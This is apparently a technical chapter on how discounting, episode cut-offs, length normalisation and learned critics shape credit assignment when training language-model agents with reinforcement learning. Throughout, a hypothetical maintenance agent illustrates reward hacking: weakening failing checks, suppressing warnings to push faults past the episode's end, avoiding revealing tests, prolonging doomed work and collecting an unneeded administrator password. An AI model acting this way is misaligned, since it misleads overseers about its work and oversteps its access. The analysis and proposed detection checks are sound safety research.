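A reward that arrives *k* turns after an action has a weight of γ<sup>k</sup>. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of these weights over an endless series of turns, and it indicates roughly how far ahead rewards matter. The *half-life*, ln 0.5 / ln γ, is the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight. For the maintenance agent, whose only reward comes at turn 200, the figures are:

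| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of the final reward at turn 10 | Weight at turn 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 turns | 14 turns | 0.00006 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 turns | 69 turns | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 turns | 693 turns | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1 | unlimited | none | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, a setting that developers can combine with an overseer's approval of each step.

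These figures treat one turn as one step, but many training programs apply γ to every token, so a reported γ is hard to interpret without its unit. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the token as the usual unit and proposes the turn instead. The maintenance agent writes about 250 tokens per turn, so about 47,500 tokens separate the tests at turn 10 from the reward. With γ = 0.999 per token, the final reward would have a weight of about 2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> at turn 10. To match 0.999 per turn, the developers would need about 0.999996 per token.

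### When discounting makes an agent hasty

If every episode lasts 200 turns and the only reward comes at the end, a low γ doesn't change which option is best at turn 10, because discounting shrinks every option's value by the same factor. Writing tests still has the higher expected return, although at γ = 0.99 its advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.015.

The discount factor can change which strategy ranks higher when a nearer reward competes with the final one. If the agent earned 0.02 for visible progress and lost it by writing tests, skipping the tests would give the higher return at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.999, where the tests are worth 0.083.

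The discount factor can also change when the agent decides to finish. Suppose it can skip writing tests and finish at turn 150 with a 30% chance of passing, or write them and finish at turn 200 with a 40% chance. At turn 10, with γ = 0.99, skipping the tests has a value of 0.073 and writing them has a value of 0.059. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.26 and 0.33, so writing the tests has the higher value. With γ = 0.99, that is true only if writing them lengthens the episode by fewer than 29 turns.

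Discounting also favours actions close to the reward. Without it, the weakened check at turn 60 has 1.5 times the advantage of the tests at turn 10. At γ = 0.99 the ratio rises to 2.5, because the weakened check comes 50 turns later.

### The price of a longer horizon

A higher γ gives later rewards more weight in the return, and most of them are unrelated to the action being evaluated. Suppose the maintenance agent received a reward at every turn, and these rewards varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that an action at turn 10 added 1 to the reward at a single later turn. The last two columns show the size of that effect relative to the noise in the return.

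| γ | Standard deviation of the return | Effect after 5 turns | Effect after 150 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.26 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 7.0 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 12.6 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Detecting the quick effect takes about 13 times as many episodes at γ = 1 as at 0.9, but at 0.9 the slow effect is almost impossible to detect. The best γ therefore depends on how long the useful actions take to produce a reward. When the only reward is a final score, lowering γ doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed, because it shrinks the signal and the noise at each turn equally.

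### A lower γ as a guard against overfitting

Pignatelli and colleagues use a formal definition of a decision problem in which γ is part of the task, along with the states, actions and rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) use two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor, γ<sub>eval</sub>, defines how well a policy really does, while γ, which can be lower, guides the search for a policy. They studied an agent that estimates from data how its environment works and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimate were right.

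The guiding γ controls how many policies the search can choose from. If the rewards are fixed and no immediate rewards tie, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the environment does next. The set of policies that can be optimal grows with γ. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and under a mild condition on the rewards, at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. A larger set makes it easier to overfit by choosing a policy that fits the errors in a small data set.

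Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, *n* is the number of samples for each combination of state and action, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π<sub>γ</sub>| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears as γ approaches γ<sub>eval</sub>. The second is the loss from relying on limited data, which grows with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100, and offsetting that would take at least 10,000 times as many samples.

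The formula shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With γ<sub>eval</sub> at 0.99, the most any policy can lose is 100 times *R*<sub>max</sub>, and at γ = 0.9 the first part of the formula alone is already 90 times *R*<sub>max</sub>. The experiments are more informative. On randomly generated problems with 10 states, raising γ kept improving performance in the estimated environment, but performance in the real one improved and then declined. The best γ was higher when there was more data.

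Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a mechanism for a similar effect in value functions. They proved that, for a standard method of learning a value function, reducing γ produces the same sequence of parameters as keeping the full γ, adding a penalty on the square of every value estimate, and rescaling the rewards and learning rate to match. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.05. The penalty discourages large estimates, which are often errors when the data set is small.

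They also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 time steps of experience and scored them on the undiscounted total reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data, though the pattern varied widely between robots. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states much more than others, because the penalty it imposes has little effect on the estimates for states that the agent seldom visits.

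These results apply only in part to language-model agents. GRPO learns neither a model of the environment nor a value function, and a software agent's histories almost never repeat, so the training data cover possible states very unevenly. A lower γ also discounts consequences by delay alone, so it would reduce the chance credit for a one-line summary at turn 10 and the deserved credit for the tests at turn 10 by the same factor.

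### OpenAI Five

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, developers can start with a low γ and raise it during training. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system makes about 20,000 moves in that time. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes.

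The later paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the settings as effective horizons in game time, which rose from 60 to 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a final γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. Even with that γ, a reward at the end of a 45-minute game was discounted to about 4% of its value at the start.

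The OpenAI team took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several horizons. Win rates against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest tried, but with diminishing returns. The team concluded that its algorithm could assign credit over 6 to 12 minutes.

A second full training run, called Rerun, suggests that the last increase in the horizon, from 360 to 840 seconds, mattered little. Rerun's horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The paper lists the last increase among changes that proved unimportant. But Rerun also had the final game version and network design from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

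OpenAI Five's style of play also changed during training. Early on, it sought large group fights instead of accumulating resources for later, and it could not recover if it fell behind. Later in training, it avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. The agent's skill and γ were both rising, so either could have caused this apparent growth in patience.

OpenAI Five also received frequent rewards for kills, gold and other signs of progress. Its success shows that a very high γ can work with plenty of data and frequent rewards, but it is weaker evidence that a very high γ would work for an agent that receives one score after 200 turns.

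### Strategies that the time weighting rewards

Discounting applies to penalties as well as rewards, so a later penalty lowers the agent's return less. Suppose the developers subtract 10 whenever the automatic checks find a serious fault. At turn 40, the agent can let the checks find a fault, or it can suppress the warning so that they don't find it until turn 190. Discounted to turn 40, the later penalty is 2.2 at γ = 0.99 and 8.6 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, hiding the fault gives the agent a higher return even if the delay makes the damage four times as bad and the penalty grows in proportion.

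The agent doesn't need to plan this. If a warning disappears by accident in some episodes, turn 40 has a higher return in those, and the update reinforces whatever the agent did on that turn. The checks still find every fault, so the total number of faults stays the same and developers who watch it would miss the change. Fewer early failures could even look like an improvement.

A penalty for failing the whole task can produce behavior that looks like persistence, because discounting shrinks a delayed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 and, by turn 100, the agent is certain to fail. If it admits this and stops, it receives the full penalty. If it repeats useless repairs until turn 200, the penalty discounted to turn 100 is only 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

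Developers sometimes penalize each turn slightly to discourage such waste, but this can encourage the agent to rush. At γ = 1 and a penalty of 0.002 per turn, the penalties for the 190 turns after turn 10 total 0.38. An ordinary episode has an expected reward of 0.30 before penalties, so the agent does better by quitting at once. Writing tests raises the expected reward to 0.40, for a net reward of 0.02, but if the tests lengthen the episode by 20 turns, the net reward falls to −0.02. Weakening a check gives a net reward of 0.07 and adds hardly any turns. If tests do add 20 turns, weakening a check is the only one of these options that is better than quitting.

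### Where the episode ends

Consequences after the end of an episode have no weight, whatever the value of γ. If the agent suppresses the warning at turn 60 instead of turn 40, the fault appears at turn 210, after the episode has ended, and brings no penalty. Raising γ to 1 removes the gain from postponing a penalty within the episode, but not the gain from postponing it past the end. Other problems can also appear only after the episode ends, such as code that passes today but is hard to maintain, or temporary files that fill a disk next week.

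How the grader treats unfinished work also affects what training favours. Giving zero to any attempt that runs out of time favours agents that submit something early, while scoring whatever exists at the cut-off favours work that looks good at that moment.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing and running code, which can take more than 12 hours per task. They considered reinforcement learning on complete tasks infeasible, so they stopped every attempt at a time limit, for example two hours, and had another model score the code against a list of criteria. They then lengthened the limit in stages. The agent's average score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, rose from 55.92 after supervised training to 62.59 after this reinforcement learning.

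The staged limit made training possible on tasks that would otherwise have been too long. But it carries the same risk as a curriculum of short tasks, since preparation that helps only in the fifth hour earns no reward under a two-hour limit. The benchmark score doesn't show whether the agent learned to skip such preparation. The KLong software also stops the agent from using the tool for ending a task too early in a run. This prevents premature exits, but it makes a long run weaker evidence of the agent's own persistence, because the software is partly responsible for the length.

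### Training language models with γ = 1

Many projects that train language models don't discount at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as a plain sum of rewards, and the training objective in *KLong* also has no discount. Methods that apply γ to every token, such as the version of PPO in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), can set it only slightly below 1 on long tasks. Even with γ at 0.9999, the final reward would have less than 1% of its full weight at turn 10 of the maintenance task.

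Some projects set γ below 1. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts rewards turn by turn and calls the right choice of γ crucial to its method. Because it discounts once per turn, the same γ would reduce rewards far less than in a method that discounts once per token. These research projects don't establish what the largest AI companies use.

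Discounting by turn can itself add noise if the algorithm compares all turns with one shared average, as this method does. Suppose the final score is the only reward in the earlier group of eight attempts with three successes. At γ = 0.99, the average return over all 1,600 turns is about 0.16, while turn 10 of a successful episode has a return of 0.15. The tests would therefore receive a slightly negative advantage even though the episode succeeded, while every action from turn 20 onward would receive a positive one. This effect cancels out over many episodes because it applies equally to any action the agent takes at turn 10, but it makes learning about early actions less reliable.

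With γ = 1, a delay within the episode doesn't reduce a reward's value, so the patient plan beats the hasty one and the agent gains nothing by hiding a fault until turn 190. But the cut-off is then the only limit on how far ahead consequences count, so developers who choose a time limit to save computing costs are also deciding which consequences count in training.

### Longer wrong answers

GRPO can make failed attempts longer for a reason unrelated to patience. The original formula divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it, a step the earlier examples left out. A failed attempt with an advantage of −0.77 is therefore penalized by 0.00077 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but by only 0.00019 per token if it is 4,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al.) argues that this leads the model to prefer longer answers when it is wrong. The effect reverses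 for correct answers, because shorter ones receive more reinforcement per token.

They tested this by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One version used GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, a modified algorithm that doesn't divide by the length or the standard deviation. Answers grew longer in both, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers while maintaining reasoning performance. The experiment changed two parts of the formula at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of length normalisation alone.

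Developers had often taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, partly because such answers contain phrases like "wait" and "let's check". Liu and colleagues found these phrases in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. The phrases became more common after training, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. PPO users face the same problem, because all five open-source PPO programs the team examined divided the loss by answer length, although the published formula does not.

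*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about GRPO. It also found that a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it learned from wrong answers as well as correct ones. The size of the effect is less certain. In a small test on 100 school-level problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO training, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each update. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of the whole answer, where correct answers dominate the update and answers keep getting shorter.

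All of this evidence comes from models that write a single answer, but the same division applies when an algorithm treats a whole agent episode as one answer. If the maintenance agent's failed attempts grew from 50,000 to 70,000 tokens, the developers might conclude that it had learned not to give up. They can test that conclusion by retraining with a constant divisor, such as the maximum length. They should also plot the lengths of successful and failed attempts separately, because useful patience should appear in the successful ones.

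### Checks on the time settings

Developers have to train with different values of γ to see its effect, since changing it after training doesn't alter the finished policy. They can start short runs from the same model at γ = 0.99, 0.999 and 1 per turn, with more than one random seed for each. They should then score all the agents on the same undiscounted outcome, as Amit and colleagues did. Besides the success rate, they should measure how often the agent writes tests, when it declares the task finished, and at which turn faults are discovered. If faults are discovered later in the runs with lower γ, although the agent introduces them equally early, the discounting is probably rewarding the agent for hiding them.

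The cut-off is easier to vary because developers can also change it for a finished agent. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved on the base model's capabilities, but that the advantage could shrink or reverse under tighter limits on interaction. The gains came mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and the trained agents' individual actions were not consistently better. Testing at one cut-off is therefore not enough, because an agent that does better than its base model at 200 turns could do worse at 100.

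Testing beyond the usual end of the episode is equally important. After turn 200, the developers can keep the software running, apply another 200 turns of ordinary changes, and count the faults that appear. If the trained agent's software passes more often at turn 200 but breaks more often by turn 400, the training has probably pushed problems past the end of the episode.

The developers can count weakened checks, suppressed warnings and abandoned repairs in the last 20 turns of an episode and compare the total with 20 turns from the middle. A difference would be only weak evidence that the cut-off affects behaviour, because the end of a task involves different work. A stronger test is to move the cut-off from 200 to 300 turns, tell the agent about the new limit, and see whether the behaviour moves with it. Suppose the agent weakens a check during turns 180 to 200 in 10% of episodes under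 the old limit and in 5% under the new one. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, the developers would need about 430 episodes at each setting to detect that difference.

Randomising the cut-off during training makes it harder for the agent to time its behaviour, but a fixed chance of ending at every turn works like a discount factor. If that chance is 1 in 200 and episodes that end early earn no reward, a distant reward loses weight as it would at γ = 0.995, and the agent again has an incentive to rush. Drawing the limit from a range such as 180 to 260 turns avoids most of this effect, because no episode ends before turn 180.

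## Deciding how far to rely on a learned value function

After the developers choose the discount factor and the cut-off, the algorithm must estimate how much each action contributed to the return. For the tests at turn 10, it can wait for the final score at turn 200 or use a prediction of that score made by a critic at turn 11. Observed scores are noisy but right on average. Predictions vary less but may be biased, meaning wrong on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias the more serious problem. More episodes reduce noise, but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

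### The temporal-difference error

The *temporal-difference error* is the reward at a turn plus the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the prediction before the action and *V*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) the prediction after it. If the critic is exact, the average error after an action equals that action's advantage.

Suppose an exact critic predicts an expected score of 0.30 before the agent writes tests and 0.40 afterwards. With γ = 1, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, so writing the tests receives this credit in every episode, including those where the software fails. If the algorithm uses the observed final score in place of the 0.40 prediction, the credit is 1 − 0.30 = +0.70 when the software passes and 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 when it fails. The average is still +0.10, but the standard deviation is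 0.49, nearly five times the average.

The critic's precision also requires data, because the critic had to learn the values 0.30 and 0.40 from passes and failures. It saves data only if it can apply what it learned from earlier episodes to similar states.

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) lets developers choose a point between these two methods. It adds up the temporal-difference errors from turn *t* onward and gives later ones less weight:

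$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate depends entirely on the critic's next prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>), so a poor critic adds noise but no bias. Lowering γ biases the estimate of the undiscounted return even when the critic is perfect, whereas lowering λ adds bias only when the critic is wrong.

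Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learned to balance a pole, walk and stand up. The best values of λ were mostly between 0.9 and 0.99, and λ = 0 introduced too much bias. 0.95 became a common default for PPO users. The robots received a reward at every time step, so the default came from tasks with much less delayed rewards than the maintenance task.

At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, a prediction error 100 steps later has a weight of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.006, in the estimate. If each turn is one step, an error at turn 200 has a weight of 0.00006 at turn 10. If each token is one step, as in most language-model training, the weight is effectively zero. The distant reward can then influence turn 10 only through the critic's prediction at a nearby turn.

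### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Bootstrapping can also slow the critic's training. If the critic learns only from its own prediction for the next turn, its value for turn 199 must change before its value for turn 198 can, and so on back to turn 10. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. It also proves that the number of states a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay, which makes learning from observed returns difficult too.

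*Reward redistribution* divides the final score among the steps of an episode so that the shares add up to the original score. The best policies provably stay the same, even if the shares are poorly chosen, because every episode still has the same total reward.

The second theorem describes the ideal division, in which no step has any expected reward still to come. This requires the average share at each step to equal the change in the expected final score:

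$$E[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The function *q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. If running the tests at turn 10 raises the expected score from 0.30 to 0.40, that action should receive a reward of 0.10 immediately. The third theorem shows that the algorithm can then compare actions in the same state by averaging their immediate rewards, without estimating later rewards. Each action has the same advantage in the redistributed task as in the original.

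The ideal shares depend on unknown expected scores, so RUDDER trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step. It uses the difference between successive predictions as the redistributed reward. This difference resembles the temporal-difference error at λ = 0, but the network learns from observed returns instead of its own predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report much faster learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. Adding RUDDER to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with long delays.

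The network can still assign credit to the wrong step. If the last state is enough to predict the score, the network can ignore the earlier action that produced that state. For the maintenance agent, the network could credit a log showing that all the checks pass instead of the tests that made them pass.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two later methods that divide the return differently. One gives every step an equal share, the approach Minsky doubted in 1961. The other uses random parts of each episode to fit step rewards to the total.

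RUDDER's theorems apply to decision problems with a finite number of states. A neural critic can change its predictions for many similar states in one update, so the exponential delay need not occur in practice. If weakening a check raises the final score, the first theorem implies that no redistribution of the reward will remove the incentive to weaken it.

### Credit before any reward arrives

Suppose the maintenance agent trains with γ = 1 and λ = 0, and the critic has learned that passing the internal checks predicts success. Up to turn 60 the critic predicts a 30% chance of passing. The agent then weakens a failing check, which now passes, and the prediction rises to 0.42. The step has a temporal-difference error of

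$$\delta_{60} = 0 + 0.42 - 0.30 = +0.12$$

The update makes weakening a check more likely, although no reward has arrived and the software is no better. If the episode then fails, the final score is 0 and the errors over the whole episode still sum to 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. Since turn 60 contributed +0.12, the errors at later steps must sum to −0.42. If the episode passes, they sum to +0.58. The credit for turn 60 is the same in both cases.

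A higher λ passes some of the later error back to turn 60. Under the table's assumptions, the prediction stays at 0.42 until the score arrives at turn 200.

| λ per turn | Credit for weakening the check if the episode fails | Credit if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.95 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.99 | +0.02 | +0.26 |
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

The common default of 0.95 therefore amounts to relying almost completely on the critic here. But if the fault came to light as early as turn 80 and the prediction dropped to zero then, the −0.42 would have a weight of 0.36 at turn 60, enough to turn the credit slightly negative.

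Training can also penalize a useful action. Suppose the weakened check has no effect on the final result, so the true chance of passing is still 30%, but the critic predicts 42%. At turn 120 the agent runs a thorough independent test. Two times out of three, the test exposes a fault and the prediction falls to 0.10. Otherwise the prediction rises to 0.70. The average prediction after the test is 0.30, which is correct, but the average error is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. Training then discourages the agent from running the test because the test corrects an inflated prediction. If the earlier prediction had been an accurate 0.30, the rises and falls would have averaged to zero.

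An agent trained this way could learn to weaken checks early and avoid tests that might expose the damage, even if neither habit raises the success rate.

### When more data corrects the critic

Further training should remove the false credit if the final check is independent of the weakened one. In that case, episodes with a weakened check pass 30% of the time, so a critic trained on observed scores should lower its prediction from 0.42 to 0.30. A one-sample version of the earlier sample-size calculation suggests that about 130 episodes with a weakened check would reveal the discrepancy reliably. If the agent weakens a check in 1% of episodes, collecting that many takes nearly 13,000 episodes. Meanwhile, the policy keeps receiving credit of up to +0.12 for each episode with a weakened check.

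The correction also requires the critic to distinguish a weakened check from one that passes because the agent repaired the software. Suppose it can't, and one passing check in ten is weakened. If episodes with a real repair succeed 43.3% of the time and those with a weakened check succeed 30% of the time, the average chance of success after a passing check is 42%. The critic's prediction is then correct on average but too high for the weakened checks. If half of the passing checks are weakened, the prediction falls to about 0.37, and weakening a check still earns +0.07. The false credit reaches zero only when every passing check is weakened.

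The critic's input may lack some information, such as which files the final check reads. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden condition determines the agent's action and the record contains only the text, the action and the reward. Two different worlds produce identical records, but the action helps in one and hurts in the other, so no amount of such data can determine whether the credit should be positive or negative.

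In the original maintenance example, more data makes the problem worse. The final check relies partly on the weakened one, so episodes with a weakened check pass 45% of the time. As the critic becomes more accurate, its prediction rises from 0.42 to 0.45, and the credit for weakening a check rises from +0.12 to +0.15. The critic now predicts the reward correctly, and the error is in the final check. Correcting it requires a measurement that the weakened check can't affect, such as a separate set of tests that the agent can't edit.

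### Credit for resources and options

An accurate critic can encourage behaviour that developers don't want, even when the final check is sound. Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. Anything that makes later success more likely, including extra time, computing power or access rights, therefore raises the value.

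Suppose the agent obtains an administrator password at turn 30 that the task doesn't require. In a few episodes the password later helps it past an obstacle, which raises the chance of passing from 30% to 33%. An accurate critic at λ = 0 gives the step +0.03 in every episode, even when the agent never uses the password. Learning the same effect from final scores would take about 3,750 episodes with the password and as many without it.

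Writing tests is valuable for the same reason, since it prepares the agent for problems that might occur. A critic that predicts higher long-term reward after patient preparation will also predict it after the agent collects access rights. The prediction is a single number, so it doesn't show which of the two the agent has done. Developers who object to unnecessary access must restrict it directly or penalize it in the reward.

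### How well critics rank individual steps

These examples assume that a critic can recognise the effect of a single step. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* on models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters that they trained to solve mathematics problems. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted the correct answers. They then sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value.

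For most of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic stayed near the 20% accuracy expected from random choice, and it improved only slightly. Its errors were also larger later in the solution, where attempts differed more. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised familiar openings and generalised poorly beyond them.

The critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in value. The two results may both hold because problems differ much more in difficulty than the possible next steps differ in quality. Suppose the chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.40 between problems and 0.10 between the next steps for one problem. A critic that predicts only the difficulty of each problem would explain 94% of the variance while ranking the steps no better than chance. In the maintenance task, such a critic could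 separate easy software from hard software without giving any useful credit for the tests.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average score of nine new continuations from each intermediate step. This made each training iteration up to five times slower for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger one. But each update was more useful, so the smaller model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger model in about two-thirds.

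Answers in the experiment were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the researchers could return to any point by giving the model the same text again. For each training episode of the maintenance task, running nine continuations from every turn would generate as many turns as about 900 full episodes, or roughly 450 million tokens. Each continuation would also require restoring the software to its exact state at that turn.

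### What made critics work on long answers

Two projects at ByteDance found that a badly trained critic could change a model's behaviour without any change in the reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Under ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell, even though the reward depended only on the final result, not on length.

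The cause was initialising the critic from a reward model, a common practice. Reward models learn to score complete answers and tend to give incomplete text low scores, so the critic's predictions rose as an answer progressed. These rising predictions produced positive temporal-difference errors, which accumulated over the answer and gave the early tokens too much credit. The model came to favour those tokens and stopped producing long chains of reasoning, even though the reward favoured careful work. *VAPO*, the second project, reports the same collapse, with the model skipping its reasoning and answering directly.

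Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on the observed scores of a fixed policy, so that its predictions matched the model's actual chance of success. During reinforcement learning, they then used λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and λ = 0.95 or 0.99 for the policy's advantages. This let the critic learn from the final score at every token and gave the policy less noisy estimates.

*VAPO* (2025) added five more changes, including a λ that depends on the answer's length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

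| Training | Yuan and colleagues, answers up to about 8,000 tokens | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6 | 5 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 (DeepSeek's result) |
| Full method without critic pretraining | not listed | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the training set-ups differed. The gap between *VAPO* and GRPO also can't be attributed to the critic alone, since several of the seven changes didn't involve the critic. The rows with one change removed are better evidence, and they show that the method was nearly useless when the critic wasn't pretrained.

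Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Relying only on observed scores, as the policy does at λ = 1, therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with the best setting. At λ = 0.99, errors more than a few hundred tokens away have little weight, so the best policy still depended on the critic for most long-range credit. This worked because the critic had learned from complete outcomes.

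The length-dependent rule in *VAPO* doesn't remove this dependence. It sets

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

where *l* is the number of tokens in the answer and α is 0.05. The effective window, 1/(1 − λ), is therefore 5% of the answer. If the maintenance agent's 50,000 generated tokens counted as one answer, λ would be 0.9996 and the window would cover 2,500 tokens, or about 10 turns. The final score would have a weight of about 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> at turn 10. The tests would earn credit only if the critic recognised their value soon after the agent wrote them.

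Both projects used mathematics problems with definite answers, where the score is hard to manipulate, so more data could correct their value functions. More data couldn't do this for a software agent whose final check relies on files the agent can edit.

### Critics for agents with many turns

Language-model agents provide less data for training a critic than older reinforcement-learning systems did. *ProAct* (2026) points out that traditional policies were small networks that could collect millions of steps quickly. Language models are much slower, which leaves their critics with high-variance estimates and often makes training unstable. *ProAct* instead estimates values by Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the results of sampled continuations.

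Another approach is to have the critic work in larger steps, such as turns instead of tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared how much a critic's predictions varied within turns and between them. Variation between turns was larger in 93.8% of episodes, which supports assigning long-range credit by turn. But changes at the boundaries between turns accounted for only 9.2% of the total squared change from one token to the next. The rest came from many small changes within turns, and averaging by turn could remove either useful detail or noise.

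*VETTA* (2026) uses a critic with one output that predicts the return before each message and another that predicts it at each token, then combines the two resulting advantages. The critic uses only some of the layers of the agent's original model to reduce computation.

*FOCUS* (2026) combines a critic with fresh continuations, sampled only from states where they should most reduce the critic's error. It uses the results to improve the value estimates and train the critic. The method assigns credit to long segments, which end whenever the software compresses the agent's history. If the maintenance agent's segments were 20 turns long, the final score would arrive about nine segments after the tests. At λ = 0.95, the score's weight would be 0.63, compared with 0.00006 when each turn is a step.

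With the same generation budget per training step, *FOCUS* outperformed both GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, deep search and locating code. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with *FOCUS* reached 55.4% accuracy, 7.2 points above the strongest alternative. This is good evidence that a critic can help an agent on longer tasks when training directs new data to the critic's weak points. But a higher score doesn't show which steps received the credit. If the maintenance agent's continuations ended with the same flawed check, the critic would learn that weakening a check is worth +0.15.

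### Inspecting the critic

Developers could avoid the critic's errors by using GRPO, which assigns a single advantage to each episode. But they would then lose the critic's turn-by-turn predictions, which they can check for unexplained rises.

In the worked example, the prediction rises by 0.12 at turn 60 without any repair to the software. The developers can sort the turns in a batch by the size of the rise and read the few hundred with the largest rises. This is far less work than reading 300 whole episodes, which contain 60,000 turns. The method will miss weakened checks if the critic doesn't react to them or if many harmless steps produce larger rises. VinePPO's results give reason to expect both problems. Zhang treats a critic's estimates as stand-ins for an action's effect until somebody has compared them with actual continuations or interventions.

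Developers can also test the critic by averaging the temporal-difference errors from the next turn to the end of the episode. If the critic is accurate in states that follow weakened checks, the average should be zero. An average of −0.12 would show that the critic overestimates those states. An average near zero would show only that the critic predicts the final score correctly, so developers must also compare its predictions with results from an independent check.

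Developers who train with GRPO can get some of the same information by training a critic on the recorded episodes without using it to update the policy. The critic's errors then can't affect the agent, although they can still mislead anyone who reads its predictions.

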